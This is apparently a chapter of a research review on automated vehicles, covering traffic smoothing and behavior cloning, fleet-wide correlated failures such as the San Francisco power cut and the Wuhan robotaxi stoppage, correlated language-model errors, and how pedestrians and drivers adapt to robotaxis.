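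The share of automated cars had quite different effects in other simulations. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues review one in which congestion disappeared once 25% of cars had ACC, and another in which the capacity gains from ACC shrank as its share grew and became losses above 60%. The studies assumed different controllers and human drivers, so there is no reason to expect a given share of automated cars to always have the same effect.

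### How few could be enough

In theory, a tiny share of automated cars can be enough. In the previous section, a long line damped a disturbance if $p\ln g+(1-p)\ln h<0$, where $p$ is the share of automated cars, $g$ is their gain, and $h$ is the gain of the other cars. If $g$ is close to zero, $\ln g$ is a large negative number, so a few automated cars can outweigh many human drivers.

Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, applied this condition to a single-lane ring, with limits on how strongly the automated car could respond. In their example, one automated car, about 0.5% of the traffic, could stabilize up to 184 human drivers. Stabilizing 400 human drivers required three automated cars.

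But traffic can be stable in this sense without being calm. In their example, each human driver amplifies the worst waves by about 2.4%, so over 184 drivers a wave grows to about 80 times its original size. The automated car then removes about 99% of it. The ring as a whole therefore counts as stable, but the drivers just ahead of the automated car would still have a rough ride.

The best settings they found also make the car nearly ignore the one ahead. It responds to the gap and to the leader's speed as weakly as the limits allow, and holds its own speed as firmly as they allow. This works for tiny disturbances, but if the leader braked hard, a real car would have to brake too and could no longer absorb the wave. Bahavarnia and Taha stress that their idealized result is very far from practice.

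### What an imitator would have done

Had the special car on the ring been a faithful copy of the other drivers, the wave would have continued.

Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, provide a proof of this, although their paper is not about imitation. They consider small deviations from steady traffic: $\tilde s$ in the gap, $\tilde v$ in the car's own speed and $\tilde v_a$ in the speed of the car ahead. The automated car's acceleration can then be split into what a person would do and a remainder $\hat u$:

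$$u=\big(\alpha_1\tilde s-\alpha_2\tilde v+\alpha_3\tilde v_a\big)+\hat u .$$

The constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ describe how strongly human drivers respond. Zheng, Wang and Li prove that a suitable $\hat u$ in one car can always stabilize the ring. In their numerical tests, it could also raise the speed of traffic by more than 6% with 5% of cars automated. A perfect clone has $\hat u=0$, so the equations are the same as for a ring with only human drivers. If that ring is unstable, it stays unstable however many of its cars are clones. The share of clones doesn't affect the damping condition either, because $g=h$.

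This argument applies to clones of ordinary drivers. In one of the three ring experiments, a trained driver did the smoothing and cut speed variation by half, so a clone of that driver might have done the same. But the driver's target speed came from an observer who calculated the average speed for the previous lap. A policy trained only on gaps and speeds would not have that number, just as the clones at the narrow gap could not see drivers waving.

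An inexact clone might also help by accident. Human drivers do not respond the same way every time, and a policy that learns to predict their average acceleration would leave out some of this randomness. If the randomness contributes to the waves, traffic with such clones could be a little smoother than human traffic, a benefit that a more accurate clone would lose.

Two studies come close to testing imitation and smoothing together. Poudel and colleagues cloned drivers from Interstate 24, using a small network that predicts a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. They used this clone to control the simulated human drivers at close range, and drew accelerations at random from a distribution for larger gaps. The imitated drivers create the disturbances, which are calmed by other cars trained separately with rewards for speed and penalties for acceleration.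 Cars trained for safety reduced the braking needed to avoid a crash by up to 80%, and cars trained for efficiency raised throughput by up to 49%. This is what we would expect if smoothing has to come from a separate objective, but no car was trained both to imitate humans and to smooth traffic.

Wang, Acedo Aguilar and Velez-Reyes (2025), in *Traffic Smoothing Through Automated Vehicle Control with Optimal Parameter Selection*, do combine two objectives in one car. Its acceleration is the sum of an ordinary car-following rule and a smoothing term,

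$$\beta\arctan(\gamma\,s\,\Delta v),$$

where $\Delta v$ is the leader's speed minus the car's own, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the smoothing. When the two cars travel at the same speed, the term is zero and the car drives normally. In simulated lines of ten vehicles, this reduced oscillations by up to 47% and fuel use by up to 2.7%, with a stronger effect at higher shares of automated cars.

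The car-following rule in this sum is a formula, but a clone of human drivers could replace it. An experimenter could then raise $\beta$ from zero and measure how much smoothing each departure from human driving produces. The anchored self-play policies discussed earlier already combine human data with a reward, but that reward does not account for traffic waves. A car that smoothed traffic strongly would also drive less like the recorded drivers, so their safety record would be weaker evidence about its own safety.

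## When every copy reacts to the same trigger at the same moment

A clone that leaves out the randomness of human driving might make traffic a little smoother, but that randomness also keeps drivers from all making the same mistake at once.

Suppose that in 99% of the situations on a road, one driver in ten does the wrong thing, and in the other 1%, six in ten do. Suppose too that the drivers who go wrong in a given situation all make the same mistake. A behavior clone does whatever most drivers did, since that matches the most recorded actions, so it goes wrong only in the rare situations. The average error rate falls from 10.5% to 1%, but when a rare situation comes up, every clone fails, whereas four in ten people would have got it right.

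A clone that chose its actions at random, with the same odds as people, would keep the mixture if each car chose independently, and it would also keep the 10.5%.

### A help desk for a thousand cars

Simultaneous errors do the most damage when the agents share a limited resource. If 1,000 driverless cars each have an independent 1% chance of needing remote help in a given hour, they produce about 10 requests an hour, give or take 3. A help desk that can answer 20 requests an hour will be overloaded in fewer than one of every 600 hours.

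Now suppose something affects every car in the same way, such as a lost network connection. All 1,000 cars request help at the same time, and the desk needs 50 hours to answer them.

Better software can hide this problem. Let $c$ be the chance of a shared event in a given hour, and $e$ the chance that a car needs help when there is no such event. The average rate of requests per car, $a$, and the correlation between any two cars, $r$, are

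$$a=c+(1-c)\,e,\qquad r=\frac{c+(1-c)\,e^2-a^2}{a(1-a)}.$$

With $c=0.001$ (about one event every six weeks) and $e=0.004$, the average rate is 0.5%, half what it was before. Until the event comes, the cars make only about 4 requests an hour, so a desk that can answer 20 is about 80% idle. The correlation between two cars is only 0.2. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the same formulas to language model errors and shows that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together.

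The danger also grows with the size of the fleet. Ten times as many cars, each with the original 1% chance, produce ten times as many independent requests, but the random variation in that number only triples. A desk for 10,000 cars therefore needs capacity for about 130 requests an hour rather than 200. An event that affected every car at once would bring 10,000 requests, which is 77 times the desk's capacity, compared with 50 times for the smaller fleet.

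### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says a car may occasionally request a "confirmation check" first. The remote worker who answers advises the car on the safest action but does not take it over, and the car then typically proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

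Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and said they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. The trouble built up toward evening. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars had handled the early stages with few problems, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

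A queue keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 200 requests an hour. At 150 requests an hour, waits are short. At 250, the queue grows by 50 every hour, and after four hours a new request has to wait an hour. A small outage that keeps requests below the limit would not reveal this problem.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, so the fleet did not freeze all at once. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand. The outage seems to have made every car more likely to request help, and the backlog of requests then turned brief checks into long stops.

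The company's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called it 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) found that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune it was an "operational management failure".

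During the outage, Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it updated the whole fleet to give the cars information about regional outages and let them cross dark intersections more decisively.

Engineers wrote the rule about confirmation checks, and human drivers have no equivalent. They face the same dark traffic signals, but each driver decides alone how to proceed, so even a thousand of them don't need outside help.

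### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cited a traffic officer who said at least 100 had stopped. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, described videos of other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis. According to The Republic, some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road.

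iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule telling each car to stop where it was. That would make Wuhan a purer case of a shared trigger than San Francisco. But Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If iFeng is right, the rule was reasonable for one car, which other traffic can usually get around, but much less so for a hundred cars on a city's main roads. Remote help was also unreliable. iFeng describes a passenger who got no help through the emergency button or the car's phone and spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before the police came. Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily, reached an agent in well under a minute.

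Baidu stopped service across the whole city and restored only part of it in August. China also suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications or remote assistance fail.

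### A better ranking that leaves everyone worse off

Copies can also do worse than varied decision-makers when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for a simple model of hiring. ("Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.)

Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

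Let $F_A$ be the average value of the first firm's hire if it uses the algorithm, and $F_H$ if it uses a human. Let $S_{AH}$ be the average value of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used a human, and define $S_{AA}$ and $S_{HH}$ in the same way. Now pick the accuracy of the algorithm at which a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either method. Then

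$$F_A+S_{AA}=F_H+S_{AH}<F_H+S_{HH}.$$

The left-hand side is the total value of both hires when both firms use the algorithm, and the right-hand side is the total when both use humans. The inequality holds because a less accurate first firm leaves better candidates for the second. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm does better by using it whatever its rival does, but together they hire worse people than they did before the algorithm existed.

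The algorithm in this argument is more accurate than the humans. When two equally good rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on a new ranking is worth more, on average, than the runner-up on the old one. A firm that adopts a shared algorithm loses the benefit of this second opinion, so it will adopt the algorithm only if the greater accuracy makes up for the loss.

This result depends on the kind of error in the rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove it for several standard models of error, but in another, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses they calculate are mostly small. In one example with three candidates, the total falls by about 4%, and in one with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and finds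 no grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

The argument applies only when agents compete for something scarce. For example, cars that all use the same slightly better route planner might crowd onto one street. But cars don't compete with each other to detect pedestrians, so the theorem gives no reason to want varied pedestrian detectors.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A city could try to avoid shared failures by licensing several companies, but this helps only if their systems fail at different times. Lines of adaptive cruise control (ACC) cars from seven makes behaved much like lines of identical cars. Language models, which learn to predict text that people wrote, also make many of the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

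*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting, in which case people would share those errors too.

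*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough comparison with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions. If $n$ forecasters are equally good and any two have errors with correlation $r$, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction

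$$r+\frac{1-r}{n}$$

of the error variance of one forecaster. At $r=0.77$, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of extra models would bring this above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Asking a different model still gives more variety than asking the same one again. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the correlation between errors in two answers from the same small model was 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the dataset. For answers from two different models, it was 0.37 to 0.60.

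Chen found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among these models, and no method of picking the best one for each question, could have got those 17 problems right.

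How often all the models failed together also depended on the test format. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the questions. With only a few options, at least one model will probably guess the right one. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often a population of models would fail together in open-ended work.

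### Repairing every copy at once

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have overstated the dangers of shared algorithms. They point out that people also make correlated errors, such as overrating attractive job candidates, so replacing people with one algorithm may lose less independence than it seems. Faults may also be easier to detect and remove in a single algorithm. And if firms can choose their own methods, their total result is at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to it.

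A shared system can also contain variety. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates and found that a shared ranking that averaged every firm's separate estimate produced the best results. Separate rankings came a close second, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate came last. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the averaged ranking might be impractical to build, since someone would have to collect all the information that the firms now gather separately.

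In traffic, there is a strong case for fixing every copy at once. Waymo could send its new rule for power cuts to every car, while nobody can update all the human drivers in a city. A company can also withdraw all its copies at once. When a storm flooded San Francisco streets on November 18, 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

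But a repair deals only with the trigger that prompted it. Waymo fixed its handling of large power cuts after one had blocked the streets. The following July 4, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A faulty update can also be a shared trigger, because it would reach every car. Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage, but it leaves the old fault in the others for longer.

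Another advantage of uniform behavior is that others can predict it. When Hammond and colleagues paired language models trained on opposite rules for emergency vehicles, the models usually blocked the road. A single rule would have prevented this. But predictability helps only if someone uses it. The Waymos in the parking lot honked at one another even though they all followed the same rule.

### When variety helps

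The value of variety depends largely on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If each failure does separate damage, the expected total depends only on the average error rate. A thousand copies that each fail half as often as a person would then do half the expected harm of a thousand people, however correlated their failures are. Correlation matters when harm rises steeply past some limit, as it does when a help desk is full or stopped cars block every route.

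Variety also has to come from agents that are about equally good. Chen tested majority votes among all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On average, a trio's vote was less accurate than its best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard test and 2 points on an easier set, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen mixed models of similar accuracy, they beat repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. That gain came from one test, and on mathematics it was smaller and not statistically significant.

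Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated firms that used language models to rank job applicants. Firms hired the weakest applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models had more correlated errors than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

For rare events that affect every car, variety may not be enough even when the systems are equally good. In the example with 1,000 cars, a desk that can answer 20 requests an hour can handle a shared event only if no more than 20 cars ask for help. If each design had its own trigger, the city would need at least 50 independent designs. Having the cars manage without the desk is more realistic, and Waymo's update and the Chinese draft standard both try to do this.

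## How people change their behavior around automated vehicles

Even if automated cars never failed together, traffic could change as they became more common, because the people around them would learn how the cars behave. The argument that a car will be safe if it imitates safe drivers depends on people responding to the car as they did to the driver it replaced. They may stop doing so once they can tell the two apart.

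### A car that always stops

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze what happens when a pedestrian wants to cross the road as a car approaches. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains that these encounters resemble the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and the worst outcome is that neither does. Like the meeting at the narrow gap, the game has two equilibria: the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the other way round. On most streets today the pedestrian waits, even with the right of way, because a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian has no reason to wait.

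An example with invented numbers shows how the share of automated cars matters. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing at once and loses 5,000 if hit. Suppose also that human drivers fail to stop for one in 1,000 people who step out, while automated cars always stop. Stepping out in front of a human driver then loses the pedestrian 5 points on average, more than the 1 point gained, so the pedestrian waits. Stepping out in front of an automated car carries no risk.

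If pedestrians can recognize automated cars, they step out in front of them and wait for the others, whatever share of the cars is automated. Nobody gets hurt, but the automated cars keep having to stop. If pedestrians can't tell the cars apart, their average loss from stepping out is $5(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of automated cars. They step out only when this is less than 1, so they wait for every car until the share passes 80% and then step out in front of every car, including those still driven by people. Just above 80%, one encounter in 5,000 ends in a collision. Collisions then become rarer as the remaining human drivers disappear.

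Real pedestrians differ from one another and learn gradually, so the change would not be this abrupt. But no problem would appear in a trial with a few unmarked cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports a similar point from Millard-Ball, that as long as people cannot tell which cars are automated, they may wait to make sure a car has seen them.

Exploitation in this game mainly causes delay. UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, summarized the likely result as a shift toward pedestrian-oriented neighborhoods, with slow trips discouraging people from adopting automated cars. Cities might welcome that, or they might put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly. Millard-Ball also points out that automated cars could exploit one another by cutting in, since the car behind would predictably brake. If many cars did this, congestion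 would get worse.

### Copies that people treat differently

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people treat a cooperative machine as they would a cooperative person. In nine online experiments, participants played short games for money with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so in a simple sense it imitated them. Participants knew which kind of partner they had.

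In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game at once, giving each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for the second player alone. In the Reciprocity game, the last move is a similar choice between sharing with a partner who has taken a risk and leaving that partner with nothing.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI agent |
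|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

The participants trusted the agent about as much as they trusted a person. In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected the agent to cooperate, compared with 79% for a person. But they felt freer to take advantage of the agent, and those who did so in the Reciprocity game reported less guilt. The small difference in Stag Hunt was not statistically significant. In that game, betraying a cooperative partner loses the betrayer points, so people seem to exploit machines for gain rather than for the pleasure of beating them. When Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the agent, the result held in Trust but was weaker in Chicken.

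The Trust figures also show how an AI agent that copies people accurately can end up with a bad policy. A first player who trusts a person gets 70 points about three times in four, or 53 on average, well above the safe 30. An agent that trusts people just as readily averages only 24. It would do better to stop trusting people, and it might learn to if its developers retrained it on its own encounters.

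This exploitation is not universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Second players in Trust cooperated with the agent 56% of the time and with people 66% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two rates were almost identical. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest amount of exploitation in Japan. Japanese participants who exploited the agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. An agent that trusts people averages 39 points when they cooperate 56% of the time, so the same policy would still be worthwhile in Japan.

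All these games were single encounters between strangers for small sums. In traffic, someone who cuts off a robotaxi also delays its passengers and the drivers behind it, and may feel worse about that.

### Drivers who stop taking turns

Automation can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet. Each pair of drivers met head-on ten times on a single-lane road. Either driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but doing so slowed that driver by 75%. Drivers earned more for arriving sooner, up to $1.50 a round.

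Some pairs of drivers drove without help. Others had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle, or automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment. A fourth group had both systems. Half the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the drivers were taking turns giving way.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
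|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering eliminated turn-taking but also reduced crashes, which occurred in 10.7% of rounds without assistance or messages. Drivers with automatic steering arrived 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned about 12 cents more per round than those without help.

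The payoffs explain why. Let $b$ be the value of an unobstructed trip and $c$ the cost of swerving by hand. Without assistance, two drivers who both go straight crash and get nothing. With automatic steering, each gets $b-c^*$, where $c^*$ is the cost of the automatic swerve. If $c^*$ is no larger than $c$, going straight is never worse than giving way, whatever the other driver does. Drivers who take turns average $b-c/2$, so automatic steering beats turn-taking if $c^*$ is less than half of $c$. It probably was, since drivers with automatic steering gave up turn-taking and still earned more than even the pairs who took turns.

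The results for the group with both kinds of assistance are more worrying. Its cars braked before swerving, which made $c^*$ larger than $c$, so taking turns would have been the best strategy. But these drivers rarely took turns, even when they could send messages.

Shirado and colleagues also switched automatic steering off halfway through the game for 15 pairs. Those drivers did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a partial recovery, and five rounds is little time to rebuild a habit. But if the effect is real, it would be dangerous when the system fails or a driver moves to an older car. A follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), found that more realistic settings encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate,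 but that automatic steering outweighed this.

In the 2023 experiment, both drivers in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it, so the experiment compared a road where no cars have automatic steering with one where all cars do. If only some cars had it, a driver might go straight, expecting the other car to swerve, when that car won't.

### Smaller gaps in front of automated cars

On real roads, researchers have mostly measured how close people drive to automated cars. But these cars also drive differently, so people may be responding to the driving and not to the automation. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, avoided this by having the same professional drive the same test car throughout. For some runs they put a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver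 kept his hands low on the wheel.

On a quiet Dutch road, eighteen people signaled the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an approaching test car. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated. Among those who then heard good things about automated cars, the average gap fell further, from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. After overtaking the test car, they also merged back closer to it, 1.3 seconds ahead instead of 1.7. But the participants only gestured and did not pull out, which made small gaps easier to accept.

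When the participants followed the test car, its appearance made no significant difference. Half kept a longer gap when the car looked automated, and half kept a shorter one. Soni and colleagues suggest that people take more risks when the automated car is behind them because they expect it to keep a safe distance, but when they follow it, they have to do that themselves. They also caution that their position sensors may have been too inaccurate to detect a small change in following distance.

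Data from American roads give some support for the first result. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched Waymo's public recordings for drivers who changed lanes just ahead of another car. Drivers left a median gap of 7.6 meters in 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 9.6 meters in 3,172 ahead of human drivers. The difference was still almost 2 meters when the cars being cut off were traveling at similar speeds.

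It is less clear that the cut-ins ahead of Waymos were more dangerous. Gaps under 5 meters were rarer there, at 9% compared with 14%, and in 91% of cases the Waymo was not gaining on the car that cut in. Waymos also tend to leave more room ahead, which may attract drivers who would otherwise have stayed in their lane. The measurements are also in doubt, because the median smallest distance during the lane change is larger than the median gap at its start, which should not happen if both describe the same separation.

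Evidence on following distance is mixed. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014), thirty people in a simulator followed a car while lines of automated vehicles drove in another lane. When those vehicles kept gaps of 0.3 seconds instead of 1.4, the participants followed more closely and spent more time within a second of the car ahead. The effect did not last when the traffic changed. Soni and colleagues list three earlier road tests with nine or ten drivers each. In two, people followed automated cars slightly more closely and drove more smoothly. In the third, people who believed in the technology kept shorter gaps, skeptics kept longer ones and the rest did not change.

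Shorter time gaps make a long line of cars less stable, so adding automated cars could make the remaining human drivers more likely to amplify a disturbance, even if the automated cars themselves damped it.

Few studies vary the share of automated vehicles. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people drove a simulated motorway four times, with automated trucks making up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the vehicles the simulator generated, in random order. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when the share was 20%, and 18.1% when it was 80%.

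Drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every share of automated vehicles, and at a higher share they followed trucks 48% of the time instead of 8%. This is enough to explain the change in short gaps, even if the trucks didn't make people more careful. If drivers kept short gaps about 31% of the time behind cars and 5% of the time behind trucks, whatever the share, the totals would be almost exactly those that Chen and colleagues measured. A measure of safety can therefore change with the share of automated vehicles even when nobody changes how they drive. However, each drive lasted only about eight minutes, so people had little time to adapt.

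### Choosing which human habits to copy

A company whose cars are too easy to exploit can make them less accommodating. In the crossing game, pedestrians would wait if cars failed to stop for slightly more than one in 5,000 people who stepped out. No company could defend such a policy, so its cars have to be assertive in milder ways, such as moving off sooner at an intersection or moving into a gap in the next lane.

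Waymo moved toward more assertive driving in 2025. A company product director told The Wall Street Journal that its cars needed this to operate at scale in San Francisco's busy traffic. A bolder car can be safer if other drivers find it more predictable, but it also relies more on them to give way. As the share of such cars grows, a bold car will more often meet another one, and neither may give way, as when two clones both go at the narrow gap.

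Tesla copied a common but illegal habit of human drivers. Some cars with its "Full Self-Driving" test software could roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update. The regulator warned in its recall notice that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

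Tesla could easily remove the rolling stop because it was a separate feature that could be switched off. A behavior clone learns such habits along with the rest of human driving, so its developers would first have to notice them before they could remove them.

### Crash records at a low share

Robotaxis now have a long safety record among human drivers. Waymo's figures through June 2026 add up to 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas. The company compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

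| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |

The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are simple calculations that allow for chance in Waymo's own crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The reductions are still far too large to be due to chance. Quartz (2026) reported 93% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians through March, but noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

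Waymo (2026) makes these comparisons regardless of who was at fault, so its total includes crashes in which a human driver runs into the back of a robotaxi. Such crashes should become rarer as more of the cars behind are automated. The robotaxi may also have contributed to the crash by braking where the driver behind did not expect it. If pedestrians and other drivers learn to force robotaxis to stop, hard braking could become more common while most of the cars behind still have human drivers.

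Waymo's safety record is strong evidence of how its cars perform among people who behave as they do today. Waymos have had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, so pedestrians would have to create dangerous situations around them about 14 times as often as they do now before that advantage disappeared. However, the totals combine miles from before and after Waymo made its cars more assertive.

Waymo's 271 million miles contain much less evidence about how safe Waymos are around each other. If 1% of the cars a Waymo meets are other Waymos, those miles include as many of these encounters as 2.7 million miles in a city where every car is a Waymo. The human benchmark is about one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles, so even if Waymos were as dangerous to each other as human drivers are, we would expect fewer than one such crash between them.

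The comparison also omits any effect that robotaxis have on crashes among everyone else. Let $A(p)$ be the harm per mile from automated cars at share $p$, and $H(p)$ the harm per mile from human drivers. Average harm per mile is

$$S(p)=p\,A(p)+(1-p)\,H(p),$$

and the effect of adding the first few automated cars is

$$S'(0)=A(0)-H(0)+H'(0).$$

Waymo's comparison estimates the difference $A(0)-H(0)$. The last term, $H'(0)$, is how much human drivers' own harm changes as automated cars appear. If automated cars cause 82% less harm per mile than people do, replacing 1% of human drivers removes 0.82% of the total harm. But if those cars made the remaining drivers 1% more dangerous, for example because they had stopped taking turns, the total would rise. If they made the remaining drivers 1% safer, the benefit would more than double.

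Comparing robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets cannot reveal this term, because all of those drivers share the streets with robotaxis. The comparison could even mislead, because if robotaxis made human drivers more dangerous, the human benchmark would go up and the robotaxis would look better. Finding $H'(0)$ requires comparing human drivers in places with different shares of robotaxis.

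### Randomizing the share

Cities with many robotaxis differ from other cities in weather, roads and much else, so simply comparing them would not be enough. Economists faced the same problem when they studied programs that help unemployed people find work. Someone who gets help may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone who didn't. A study that compares the two then counts the job twice, as a gain for one and a loss for the other.

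Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues solved this in a French experiment, published in 2013 as *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They sorted 235 local employment areas into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, a lottery decided whether none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible young job seekers in an area would be offered intensive help. A second lottery chose which individuals got the offer.

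Suppose 20% of job seekers find stable work in areas without the program. In areas where half get help, 22% of those with help and 18% of those without it find stable work. Within those areas the program seems to add four percentage points, but the average is still 20%, so it has only moved jobs from one group to the other. The two lotteries make it possible to detect the fall from 20% to 18% among people without help, which an experiment in a single area would miss.

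The real results were similar but less extreme. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those not offered it. The gain soon faded, and part of it came from taking jobs that other job seekers would have gotten, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the program had very little net benefit.

A regulator could do the same with robotaxis by using a lottery to decide which cities get many, which get few and which have to wait. Researchers would then compare how people drive in each city, including how often they crash when no robotaxi is involved. The areas would have to be large, because people carry habits from one neighborhood to the next.

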